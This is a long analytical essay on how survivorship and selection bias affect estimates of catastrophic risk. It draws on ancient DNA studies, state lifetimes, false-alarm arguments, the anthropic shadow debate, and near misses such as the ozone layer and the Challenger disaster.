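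Disease is another possible cause of the decline. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* examined DNA from 108 people buried in Scandinavia and found plague in at least 17% of them, with three separate outbreaks in about 120 years. Plague was common among them, but the DNA does not show how many people it killed, and researchers still disagree about what caused the decline.

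Ancient DNA can also show whether the people who lived after a crash descended from those who lived before it. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline*, studied 132 genomes from a stone tomb at Bury, about 50 km north of Paris. One community buried its dead there shortly before 3000 BC. After a gap, people used the tomb again until about 2470 BC.

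Three quarters of the people in the earlier group had a close relative in the tomb, but none had a relative in the later group. Simulations showed that the later group was not simply a continuation of the earlier one. On average, about 84% of the later group's ancestry came from a population that had lived in Iberia. Between the two periods, forest had grown back over the surrounding land.

The first group may have suffered a disaster. Some of the people in the tomb carried plague or relapsing fever, and an unusual number of the group's dead were young. Seersholm and colleagues note that rapid population growth could also explain the young dead.

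Both groups at Bury were farmers, so a list with one line for each technology would show no failure there. Nobody knew that the community that first used the tomb had disappeared until researchers could read its DNA. Historians of technology could not have left these people out deliberately, because no written record of them existed.

### The palaces and their tablets

In a later case, the people of Greece survived but lost the skill of writing. In the centuries before 1200 BC, scribes in the Greek palaces recorded sheep, oil, land and rations on clay tablets, in a script that scholars call Linear B. The palaces then burned, and no one in Greece seems to have written anything for about four hundred years. When Greeks began writing again, in the eighth century BC, they used an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians and had no memory of the old script.

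The palaces fell during a wider collapse of states around the eastern Mediterranean. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, dates this collapse to roughly 1177 BC but notes that it took decades.

Writing was probably easy to lose because so few people used it. Scribes needed it for palace accounts, and once the palaces were gone, there was no reason to employ scribes or train new ones. Greek speakers went on farming and telling stories without it. In 1952 the architect Michael Ventris showed that the language of the tablets was an early form of Greek, so the language had outlived the script.

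Because the Greeks had lost writing, no one at the time left an account of what had happened, and later Greeks knew of the palaces mainly through legend. The tablets survived by accident. Scribes normally left them unfired, and damp clay would eventually have crumbled, but the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them hard. Archaeologists therefore have excellent records from the last months of some palaces but very little from the prosperous years before.

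### Do old states become safer?

Lists of states include many more failures, enough to test whether survival makes a state stronger. If states learn from the crises they survive, or if fragile states fail early and sturdy ones remain, the hazard rate should fall as states age.

In 2011, the scientist Samuel Arbesman studied the lifetimes of 41 empires from the period 3000 BC to AD 600. The lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant hazard produces. An empire that had lasted two centuries was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted twenty years.

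Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average. If their risk of ending had been constant, half should have ended within 207 years, and the actual median was 210. That risk is about 0.34% a year, which gives an empire of any age a 72% chance of lasting another century. In a formal test, Ciliberti found no significant departure from the exponential pattern that a constant risk would produce. The test was somewhat lenient because it used an average taken from the same data, and as Ciliberti notes, failing to find a departure does not prove there is none.

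Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different answer in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern appeared in two databases, Kemp's and one called Seshat that archaeologists and historians compile, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

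| Study | Sample | Average lifetime | Risk of ending as states age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires | About 220 years | Constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | 298 years | Constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states in Kemp's database, 291 in Seshat | About 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then constant |

States age much more mildly than people. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* compares their ageing with the human risk of dying, which doubles every six or seven years. A state's risk of collapse stops rising at about the age of two hundred. The three studies agree that the risk is roughly constant from then on, and disagree mainly about young states.

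Forgotten states might account for part of that disagreement. Historians are less likely to know about a state that lasted ten years than one that lasted three hundred. Suppose 1,000 states each face a constant one-in-300 risk of ending each year. About 154 of them will end within fifty years. If half of those leave no record, historians will know of 923 states and will calculate that only 8% ended in their first fifty years. Among the states that reached fifty, 15% will end in the next fifty. The risk will seem to have nearly doubled with age, although it never changed. Forgotten states could explain the whole of a two-century rise only if some of them had lasted more than a century, which seems less likely.

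Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states do lose resilience, perhaps because they damage their environment, become more complex or grow more unequal. *Resilience* describes one of their examples, the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, whose societies went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. Riris and colleagues found the opposite among prehistoric populations, which recovered better where downturns were more frequent. Both findings could be true, since a population may learn from hard times while its institutions grow rigid, but together they give optimists no general rule that experience makes societies safer.

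None of the three large comparisons found that older states were safer, so the Lindy effect doesn't seem to apply to states. Kemp mentions a partial exception, research on 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifetimes followed a power law. That pattern would mean a dynasty's risk of ending falls with age, but 22 is a small sample for establishing this.

Empires also showed few outward signs that they were about to end. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, empires were about as large in their last years as they had been over their whole lives. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived empires usually shrank slightly first. Shortly before the end, an official in a short-lived empire could have pointed to generations of growth and no lost territory.

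### What ends when a state ends

A state's end may not be a disaster for the people who live in it. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources by force and impose rules on the population of a territory. The database covers more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present. The ends it records include a complete collapse of government and economy, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from a republic to an empire, after which Romans still had their cities, laws and language.

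Kemp's database also leaves out thirty societies because experts disagree about their dates or because it is unclear whether they were states. They include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), some of the best-known examples in popular books about collapse. Leaving them out makes the dates in the database more reliable, but a reader cannot use it to work out how often civilisations collapse.

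Some scholars doubt the categories "state" and "empire" themselves. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything*, criticised projecting the modern idea of a state onto ancient societies. Kemp answers that such objections usually attack an outdated definition, in which a state must have a monopoly on violence, and that a broader one can cover both ancient Egypt and the modern United States. The historian Susan Reynolds raised a similar doubt about the word "empire", which can group together societies with little in common. This is a serious problem for anyone calculating an average lifetime. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium count as one empire that lasted more than a thousand years, while each Chinese dynasty counts separately. Counting the Chinese dynasties as one empire too would replace many short lifetimes with a very long one.

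Three of the cases show how differently a state, a culture and a population can fare.

| Case | Government | Skills and culture | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome becomes an empire | Changed form | Continued | Continued |
| Greece after about 1200 BC | Palace states ended | Writing lost, language kept | Continued, probably in smaller numbers |
| Farmers at Bury after about 3000 BC | No state to lose | Farming continued, building of great stone tombs stopped | Largely replaced |

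A change in tools or buildings also does not reliably show what happened to the people who used them. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* compared ancestry with archaeological finds. Among the earlier foragers, tool styles changed while ancestry stayed the same, but the two major cultural changes of the farming period came with the arrival of new people.

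The fall of a state can be good for most of its subjects. Resilience quotes an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was about three quarters of the maximum possible, at which one person would own everything beyond what the rest needed to survive. Some people who had paid for the empire's armies and palaces may have lived better after it fell, though others lost the trade and protection it had provided.

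Civilisational continuity requires institutions, knowledge and population to survive together, so it breaks more often than species die out and less often than dynasties fall. No database yet measures it directly. The hundreds of lost states also cannot simply be counted as failed transitions, because most fell to invaders, rivals or rebels when no major technological change was under way.

### Looking for collapses

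Researchers can also make the past look worse than it was, because a society that abandoned its cities is more interesting to write about than one that got through a drought by storing grain. Dániel Kondor told Complexity Science Hub that "everybody is fascinated with the collapse of large-scale complex societies".

The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2021, criticised their own field for concentrating on crisis and collapse in its research on past climate change and neglecting societies that adapted. Some farming communities in the eastern Roman Empire, for example, did well in the sixth century when climate change brought wetter winters. Anyone who estimates the danger of climate change from studies of collapse alone will overestimate it, just as someone who studies only surviving companies will overestimate profits.

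Choosing cases by their outcome can also suggest false causes. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the standard demonstration in 1990. The governments of several fast-growing economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, had kept trade unions weak by force, and some scholars concluded that this had helped the economies grow. Geddes looked at developing countries more broadly, including slow-growing ones, and found almost no connection between repressing unions and growth, since many governments that repressed unions also had poor economies.

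Researchers can easily make the same mistake when studying collapse. If 100 societies suffer a severe drought and 20 collapse, a researcher might study those 20, find that 16 were highly unequal, and conclude that inequality makes societies fragile. But if 64 of the 80 survivors were also highly unequal, the proportion is 80% in both groups, and inequality made no difference. The researcher could discover this only by studying the survivors too.

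Optimists face the same requirement when they explain success. People solved problems in every society that came through its transitions, but they also solved problems in societies that fell, as Joseph Tainter argued about Rome. Problem-solving can explain the difference only if the survivors did more of it or did it better, which we cannot learn by looking at survivors alone.

The two kinds of selection also do not cancel out. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 technologies that spread successfully, and Riris and colleagues count 154 prehistoric downturns. Combining these into a success rate of 24 out of 178, or 13%, would be meaningless, because the result depends on how many successes one group looked for and how many failures the other looked for, and the two groups counted different kinds of things. Calculating a usable rate would require a list of societies chosen without regard to what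 became of them.

### People once feared coffee

People who argue about new technology also choose their examples. A common reply to warnings about AI is that people once feared coffee too, and coffee turned out to be fine. In a public debate in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a longer list of such fears, including the Catholic church's worries about the printing press and the belief that passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 km/h. He also mentioned a website that collects old newspaper cuttings of mistaken predictions.

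One false alarm shows that false alarms happen. It is evidence about the next alarm only if it represents alarms in general, which depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90% of alarms are false or that only 50% are. If they pick one past alarm at random and it proves false, they should become 64% confident in the higher figure. If an advocate instead searched for a false alarm to show them, they should stay at 50%, because the search would have succeeded at either rate.

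A website that collects mistaken predictions leaves out the accurate ones, so even thousands of cuttings cannot show how often warnings are mistaken. It would omit the doctors who warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and the critics of hydrogen airships, because both groups were right.

People call a fear a false alarm only after the technology has turned out to be safe. The claim that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turned out to be safe is therefore close to true by definition. It applies to a new technology only if that technology will also turn out to be safe, which is the question in dispute.

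More charitably, the speaker may be mentioning coffee to remind listeners that societies often panic over harmless novelties. This is reasonable, but listeners also know of cases, such as cigarettes, in which people worried too little. Choosing between the two reminders requires knowing which mistake is more common, and few people who use either have tried to find out.

Many of the usual counterexamples are also not evidence about how often warnings are right. Chemists introduced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and for about forty years hardly anyone raised an alarm. This case shows that dangers can go unnoticed, but for most of that time there was no warning to check.

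Whether the fear of coffee houses was mistaken depends on whether one counts the overthrow of a king as a harm. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because people met there to criticise the government. He gave up within days, but he was right that they could be politically dangerous. In July 1789, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the storming of the Bastille.

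People who worry about AI use single examples too. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has told this story as a warning against being too sure that highly intelligent machines are impossible. The story shows that experts can be wrong about such things, but it doesn't show how likely any particular machine is, since experts have also called perpetual motion impossible and were right.

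An accurate warning can also look like a false alarm if people act on it. Will Petillo makes this point in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about replies to people who fear disaster. Most predictions of doom have been religious, and Petillo considers only those that many relevant experts supported: mass starvation from overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo counts the first as mistaken and the other three as real dangers that people have averted or reduced, at least so far.

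Petillo admits that four cases one person recalled from memory are a small and uncertain sample. It is also hard to prove that a disaster would have happened if nobody had acted. The evidence is best for ozone, because chemists worked out how the damage occurs and satellites measured it. Yet if the ozone layer recovers completely, people a century from now may remember only that scientists predicted a catastrophe that never happened.

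## Does it matter that nobody could have recorded humanity's extinction?

Archaeologists learned about the vanished farmers of Bury because other people survived to dig up their tomb. If all humans had died out, nobody would have been left to find the evidence. Anyone who studies human history will therefore find that humanity survived, however likely extinction was. Some researchers conclude that this record of survival is no evidence of safety.

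The term "anthropic shadow" refers to past catastrophes that nobody could discover because they would have left no observers. Most research on it concerns natural disasters and physics experiments, but the same reasoning would apply to any technological transition that could have killed everyone.

### A particle collider in New York

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. A safety report argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, so if such a disaster were possible, natural collisions would almost certainly cause it long before the collider did. The Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, which seems reassuring.

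Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that our long survival can give us a false sense of security. Suppose something destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by chance, and all the observers would live in them. These observers would see a history of survival as long as ours, even though they were in great danger.

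Tegmark and Bostrom then looked for evidence that did not depend on our survival. A planet that had collapsed into a black hole would still pull on its neighbours, so astronomers would notice. People on Earth might well have survived the loss of Neptune, yet none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years.

This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If vacuum decay were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They concluded with 95% confidence that it strikes any given place less than once every 2.5 billion years on average.

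*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objected that the argument works only for dangers that also prevent planets from forming. If a danger destroys existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of producing observers as one that forms early, so we can't infer anything about the danger from the Earth's age. Vacuum decay would prevent planets from forming, but hostile robots that colonise space, another of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples, probably would not.

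### From one in two to one in eleven

People can sometimes survive a dangerous event, so the record may contain some of these events but understate how often they happen. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) proposed a simple model of this, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed it further. In the model, P is the chance that a dangerous event happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does.

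Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. According to one disputed theory, Toba reduced the human population to about a thousand. Suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a million years, P, is 0.5, and the chance that humanity survives it, Q, is 0.1. Of a thousand planets like the Earth, 500 would have no eruption in that time, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

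The general formula for the frequency that survivors should expect to find is

observed frequency = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The gap is larger for deadlier events. If Q is 0.01, the true chance is about 50 times the observed frequency. If Q is zero, survivors never find such an event in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They criticised the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, because it relied partly on how long the solar system has lasted.

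Some people who accept the anthropic shadow expect its effect to be moderate. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. Turchin worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could trigger it.

### Thomas's reply

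The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks there is no such bias to correct. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas accepts the calculation that leads from one in two to one in eleven, but points out that it predicts the record from a known risk, whereas a historian has to estimate the risk from a known record.

Suppose that humans have lived through n periods and k eruptions. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the chance of k eruptions in n periods is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. People also had to survive every eruption, which has a chance of qᵏ. The likelihood of the whole record is therefore proportional to

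pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor does not depend on p, so it multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis by the same number and does not change how they compare. The best estimate of P is therefore k/n, as it would be if eruptions were harmless. The 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues contains a formula of the same form.

Thomas compares this to a dog that sometimes barks when a tossed coin lands heads. If the dog has stayed quiet, there were probably few heads. But someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

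The effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues remains, but another effect cancels it. Suppose Q is 0.1, P is either 1/11 or 1/2, and a society has survived eleven periods and one eruption.

| Evidence | Chance if P is 1/11 | Chance if P is 1/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the lower risk |
| There was one eruption, given that people survived | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher risk |
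| People survived, and there was one eruption | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for the lower risk |
| There was one eruption, and eruptions are harmless | 38.6% | 0.54% | 72 to 1 for the lower risk |

Among societies that survive, a record of one eruption in eleven periods is typical of the higher risk. Someone who looked only at that row would conclude that the danger was greater than the record suggests. But a society would be very unlikely to survive for so long if the risk were that high. Together, the society's survival and its record favour the lower risk by 72 to 1, the same ratio as if eruptions had never threatened anyone.

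Thomas treats events that nobody could survive (Q = 0) the same way. A long history without such eruptions is strong evidence that they are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row is strong evidence that a coin seldom lands heads. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but that is true for any event that has not happened yet, including harmless ones.

In the same formula, the factor qᵏ favours high values of Q only if k is at least one, so survival is evidence of skill only if a society has faced an eruption. With a uniform prior for Q, Laplace's rule puts the chance of surviving the next eruption at 2/3 after one survived eruption and 3/4 after two. A society that has never faced an eruption can conclude from its long history that eruptions are rare, but not that it would survive one.

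### Centenarians and a fishing net

Thomas also explains why the worry is persuasive. In one example, David looks for ten people aged a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because David would have found some centenarians even if it were quite unhealthy. But if he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence for the diet, even though he would end up with the same kind of group.

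The first group could not have included anyone who had died young, but Thomas shows with another example that this is not quite why it is worthless. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally, her catch is little evidence of how many small fish there are. But if Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including how she came to have that net.

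The historian who studied only surviving societies was in the same position as David was when looking for centenarians. Thomas argues that humanity is not in that position, and imagines an observer called Jill who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill learns how many eruptions there have been on Earth and that people survived them all. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can use the Earth's survival as evidence in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

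This is a strong argument if Jill would have studied the Earth anyway. But if she had searched thousands of planets for one that still had people on it, she would be like David looking for centenarians. Jack's position therefore depends on whether he is more like someone who studies a planet chosen in advance or someone who can only study one whose people survived.

### Correcting the 200,000-year record

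Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tested corrections for the anthropic shadow when they estimated the natural risk of extinction. They reasoned that a species might need a long time to develop before any of its members could study its past. Those members would always find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world was, so counting that history as evidence of safety might be misleading.

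In one of their models, people become observers at a fixed time, and only survival after that time counts as evidence. If *Homo sapiens* had become observers 190,000 years into its 200,000-year history, only 10,000 years of evidence would remain, and the strictest limit on the natural risk of extinction would weaken from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 700. If people had become observers only today, there would be no limit.

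Thomas argues that this correction discards good evidence. People learned from fossils and other research that humans took a long time to develop. Since humans exist, the species must have survived that long, which would have been unlikely if extinction were common. The correction assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, so it counts only their survival since then as evidence.

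Thomas instead calculates the chance of everything we know, which is that humans have survived until now and that they had become observers by now. It is the product of two factors:

e^(−μt) × (chance of having become observers by now, given survival)

The first factor is the uncorrected formula, with t equal to the full 200,000 years. The second does not depend on the hazard rate μ, so on this argument the original limit needs no correction.

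Thomas reaches a similar result for vacuum decay. The region of space that contains the Earth has lasted the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Thomas uses that fact directly to get a minimum average interval of 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

### A double six

The dispute depends on whether the evidence is that this civilisation survived or that some civilisation survived and can now ask about it. The two are equivalent if there has only ever been one civilisation, but they differ if there have been many, perhaps on other planets.

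Suppose a civilisation has to get through six transitions, and failing any of them would kill everyone. A particular civilisation is 34 times as likely to get through all six if the success rate for each is 90% as if it is 50%, so learning that it survived is strong evidence of a high success rate. But if a thousand civilisations try, at least one will almost certainly get through at either rate, so learning only that some survived is almost no evidence of a high rate.

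The same mathematics applies to the origin of life. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) considers an outside observer who picks one planet and finds life on it. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that life develops on a planet rises from 50% to 67%. If the observer learns only that at least one of a thousand planets has life, the estimate rises to 50.05%.

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a related mistake, which he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. Someone walks into a room just as a gambler rolls a double six, and concludes that the gambler must have been rolling for a long time. Earlier rolls have no effect on this one, so the double six is no evidence that there were any. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is not evidence that many other civilisations exist, since their existence would not have made humanity any safer.

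Other philosophers replied that the visitor may not have walked in at random. If the visitor waits outside and the gambler calls them in only after rolling a double six, being called in is evidence of many rolls, because a long series is more likely to include a double six.

How the visitor comes to enter also affects what they can learn about the dice. Suppose the dice are either fair or loaded to give a double six half the time. A visitor who walks in at random and sees a double six has evidence favoring loaded dice by 18 to 1. But if the gambler was always going to roll until a double six came up and then call the visitor in, seeing one is no evidence that the dice are loaded. The anthropic shadow argument assumes that humanity is in the position of this second visitor.

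People still disagree about which comparison is right. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) asks whether the existence of life supports theories in which many histories are real. It acknowledges the standard reply that we should take life for granted rather than treat it as evidence, because only a history with life contains anyone to ask the question. Its argument depends on rejecting that reply, as does Thomas's, which counts humanity's survival as evidence.

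### When the risk differs from place to place

Even if there are many civilisations, survival is good evidence that a civilisation is one of the safer ones, as long as some face more danger than others. Suppose that 500 civilisations have a 90% chance of getting through each of six transitions, and another 500 have only a 50% chance. About 266 of the first group and 8 of the second will survive all six. Anyone alive after the sixth transition therefore has about a 97% chance of living in one of the safer civilisations.

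This also answers an objection that the writer Scott Alexander raised in the discussion of a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Most planets cannot support life, but nobody should be surprised to live on one that can, since observers could not live anywhere else. Alexander asked why the same reasoning did not apply to catastrophes. Another participant, Trammell, replied that the Earth's long history is evidence about the Earth, though it does not show that most other planets are safe. The longer people survive here, the more likely it is that the Earth is safe and has not just been lucky.

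The shadow is therefore most plausible for a risk that is the same everywhere but of unknown size. Vacuum decay could be such a risk, because the laws of physics would determine its rate. The danger from a technological transition probably varies much more, since it depends on a society's institutions and people's decisions. Even so, inventions that are dangerous everywhere, such as the black balls in Bostrom's urn, might expose all civilisations to some shared risk.

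### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

For a risk that is the same everywhere, the answer depends on what people should infer from their own existence. Philosophers have proposed two main rules. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories with more observers, in proportion to their number. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, such as all humans.

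In the discussion of Rose's post, Trammell compared the two rules using a planet that lasts at most two years and has one inhabitant each year. The chance of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two values are initially equally likely. You find yourself in the second year. With one planet, both rules lower the probability that the chance was 1/2 from 50% to 36%, so survival is evidence of safety under either rule.

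Lukas Finnveden then pointed out that the rules disagree if there is a second planet with the same risk. The table shows the probability that someone in the second year would assign to the higher risk. In the bottom row, the evidence is that at least one observer exists in the second year. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50%.

| Rule | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
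|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Self-sampling from everyone | 36% | 39% | 41% |
| Self-sampling from second-year observers only | 36% | 43% | 50% |

The full anthropic shadow appears only if there are very many planets and the reference class excludes everyone who lived before the danger. Finnveden called such a class wild, and Trammell thought nobody had argued for it.

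The middle row assumes a constant population. If a planet has a hundred times as many people in its second year as in its first, almost all observers live in the second year at either level of risk. With very many planets, the 41% then rises to nearly 50%, and most of the shadow returns. This could matter because human numbers have grown enormously since the start of farming. According to Finnveden, the figure falls back towards 36% if the reference class includes many other observers whom the danger does not affect.

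Both rules have strange consequences. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far, and that a future toss of a fair coin will decide whether humanity ends at 200 billion people or at 200 trillion. If you are a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, you are a thousand times as likely to be among the first 100 billion with the smaller total as with the larger one. The self-sampling assumption therefore implies a 99.9% chance that the coin will land on the early ending. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which predicts an early end for humanity from how few people have lived so far.

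Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people will exist as a result. In normal situations, someone who knows the chance of an event should set their confidence in it equal to that chance. Thomas acknowledges that this principle is controversial and that the reply to the anthropic shadow depends on it.

The self-indication assumption has the opposite problem, since it favours theories with enormous populations. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) find a similar fault in full non-indexical conditioning, a rule the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006. Under this rule, a person they call Alice treats as evidence the fact that someone with exactly her memories exists somewhere. The more observers there are, the more likely it is that one of them has those memories. With the priors Brewer and colleagues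 chose, Alice could spend her whole life in a prison cell and still be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

They prefer full indexical conditioning, which adds to Neal's evidence the assumption that Alice was a random pick from all observers. A larger population makes it more likely that Alice exists but less likely that she would be the one picked, and these effects cancel. If there are N suitable planets and each has a chance x of producing observers, the likelihood of Alice's evidence is proportional to

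1 − (1 − x)ᴺ

This is the chance that at least one planet produces observers. If there are a million suitable planets, Alice's existence is evidence against values of x far below one in a million, but it is hardly any evidence for one in two over one in a thousand.

This rule gives different results for catastrophes in different periods. Asteroids threatened life on Earth for billions of years before there were any observers. Life had to survive them for the planet to produce observers, so if there are many similar planets, our existence reveals little about how likely that survival was. This rule therefore implies that the shadow over this early period is real, although Thomas's rule does not.

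But people already existed when farming, industry and nuclear weapons arrived. Brewer and colleagues say that a reference class must be at least as large as the group being studied. So to learn what share of people live after a danger, Alice must include people who lived before it in her reference class. This rules out the bottom row of the table, though population growth could still bring the middle row close to the bottom one.

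*Antropocentric Bias* questions whether reasoning about observers needs special rules. It argues that the same reasoning applies to any set of things when nobody is sure how the sample arose, and that established probability methods can already handle such cases. Thomas's examples of the centenarians and the fishing net support this view, because neither depends on whether the reasoner could have failed to exist.

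### Disasters that leave someone to record them

The anthropic shadow covers only disasters that would have left nobody to study them. Ćirković and colleagues say it biases estimates of a danger only if the danger could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and the estimate relies mainly on evidence from the Earth. A collision with a passing black hole, for example, meets the first two conditions but not the third, because astronomers can estimate its probability from what they know about nearby stars.

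Most failed transitions would not meet the first condition. When the Greek palaces burned and writing disappeared, people went on living in Greece, and their descendants eventually dug up the palaces' clay tablets. A modern society could lose its government, its cities and most of its population and still leave millions of people who knew what had happened. Lists of transitions may omit such failures for ordinary reasons, such as lost records or a historian's choice of cases, but people could have observed them.

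Some disasters fall in between, because they might or might not kill everyone. Suppose an all-out nuclear war would have a 90% chance of leaving survivors, and the chance of such a war since 1945 was 50%. The formula of Ćirković and colleagues then gives an observed frequency of 47%, so even on their account the record would understate the danger by only about 6%. The years without a nuclear war are nearly as informative as they would be if such a war had been certain to leave survivors.

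## What can be learned from near disasters and from the details of each case?

A tally records each past transition only as a success or a failure. Six comfortable successes and six narrow escapes give the same tally, but they justify very different forecasts. To tell them apart, people have to look at the details of each case.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". An army may fight one war in a generation, and most power companies have never had a serious reactor accident. One strategy is to study each event in more detail. A company may have bought only one foreign rival, but its staff made hundreds of smaller decisions during the takeover and saw the results of many of them. Another strategy is to treat the event as one of several that could have happened, and to study the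 outcomes that nearly occurred.

There is also a mathematical reason to look beyond the tally of past cases. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can reliably estimate, to within a given percentage, the combined probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample unless it assumes something about how the probabilities are distributed. For example, an ecologist who has caught a hundred butterflies can't reliably estimate from the counts alone how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. A disaster that has never happened is like a species not yet caught, so forecasting it requires some knowledge of how such disasters come about.

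The ozone layer shows how much we can learn from a disaster that nearly happened. The chemicals that damaged it contained chlorine, but industry could have developed similar ones with bromine, which destroys ozone up to about a hundred times as effectively. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for research on ozone, said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that the world would then have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to find the cause. The treaty that phased out these chemicals counts as one success in a tally of cases, but on Crutzen's account that success required skilled diplomacy and the luck that industry had used chlorine instead of bromine.

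### A warning or a reassurance?

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. March and colleagues noted that it can support opposite lessons. When two airliners almost collide, the incident is evidence that collisions are a real danger, and also that pilots can avoid them.

The right lesson to draw from a near disaster depends largely on what prevented the disaster. A count of safe landings doesn't distinguish a flight whose pilot saw another plane a minute away and turned from one whose pilot saw nothing and missed the other plane by twenty metres. In the first case, a safeguard worked with time to spare and will probably work again. In the second, the next such encounter could end in a collision.

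The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. NASA managers had wrongly treated earlier flights as proof of safety. Richard Feynman criticised this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official inquiry's report.

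Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. All 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last launch had returned safely. The chance of that is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. The safe returns could hardly settle which estimate was right, because they were less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

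Feynman looked instead at earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100.

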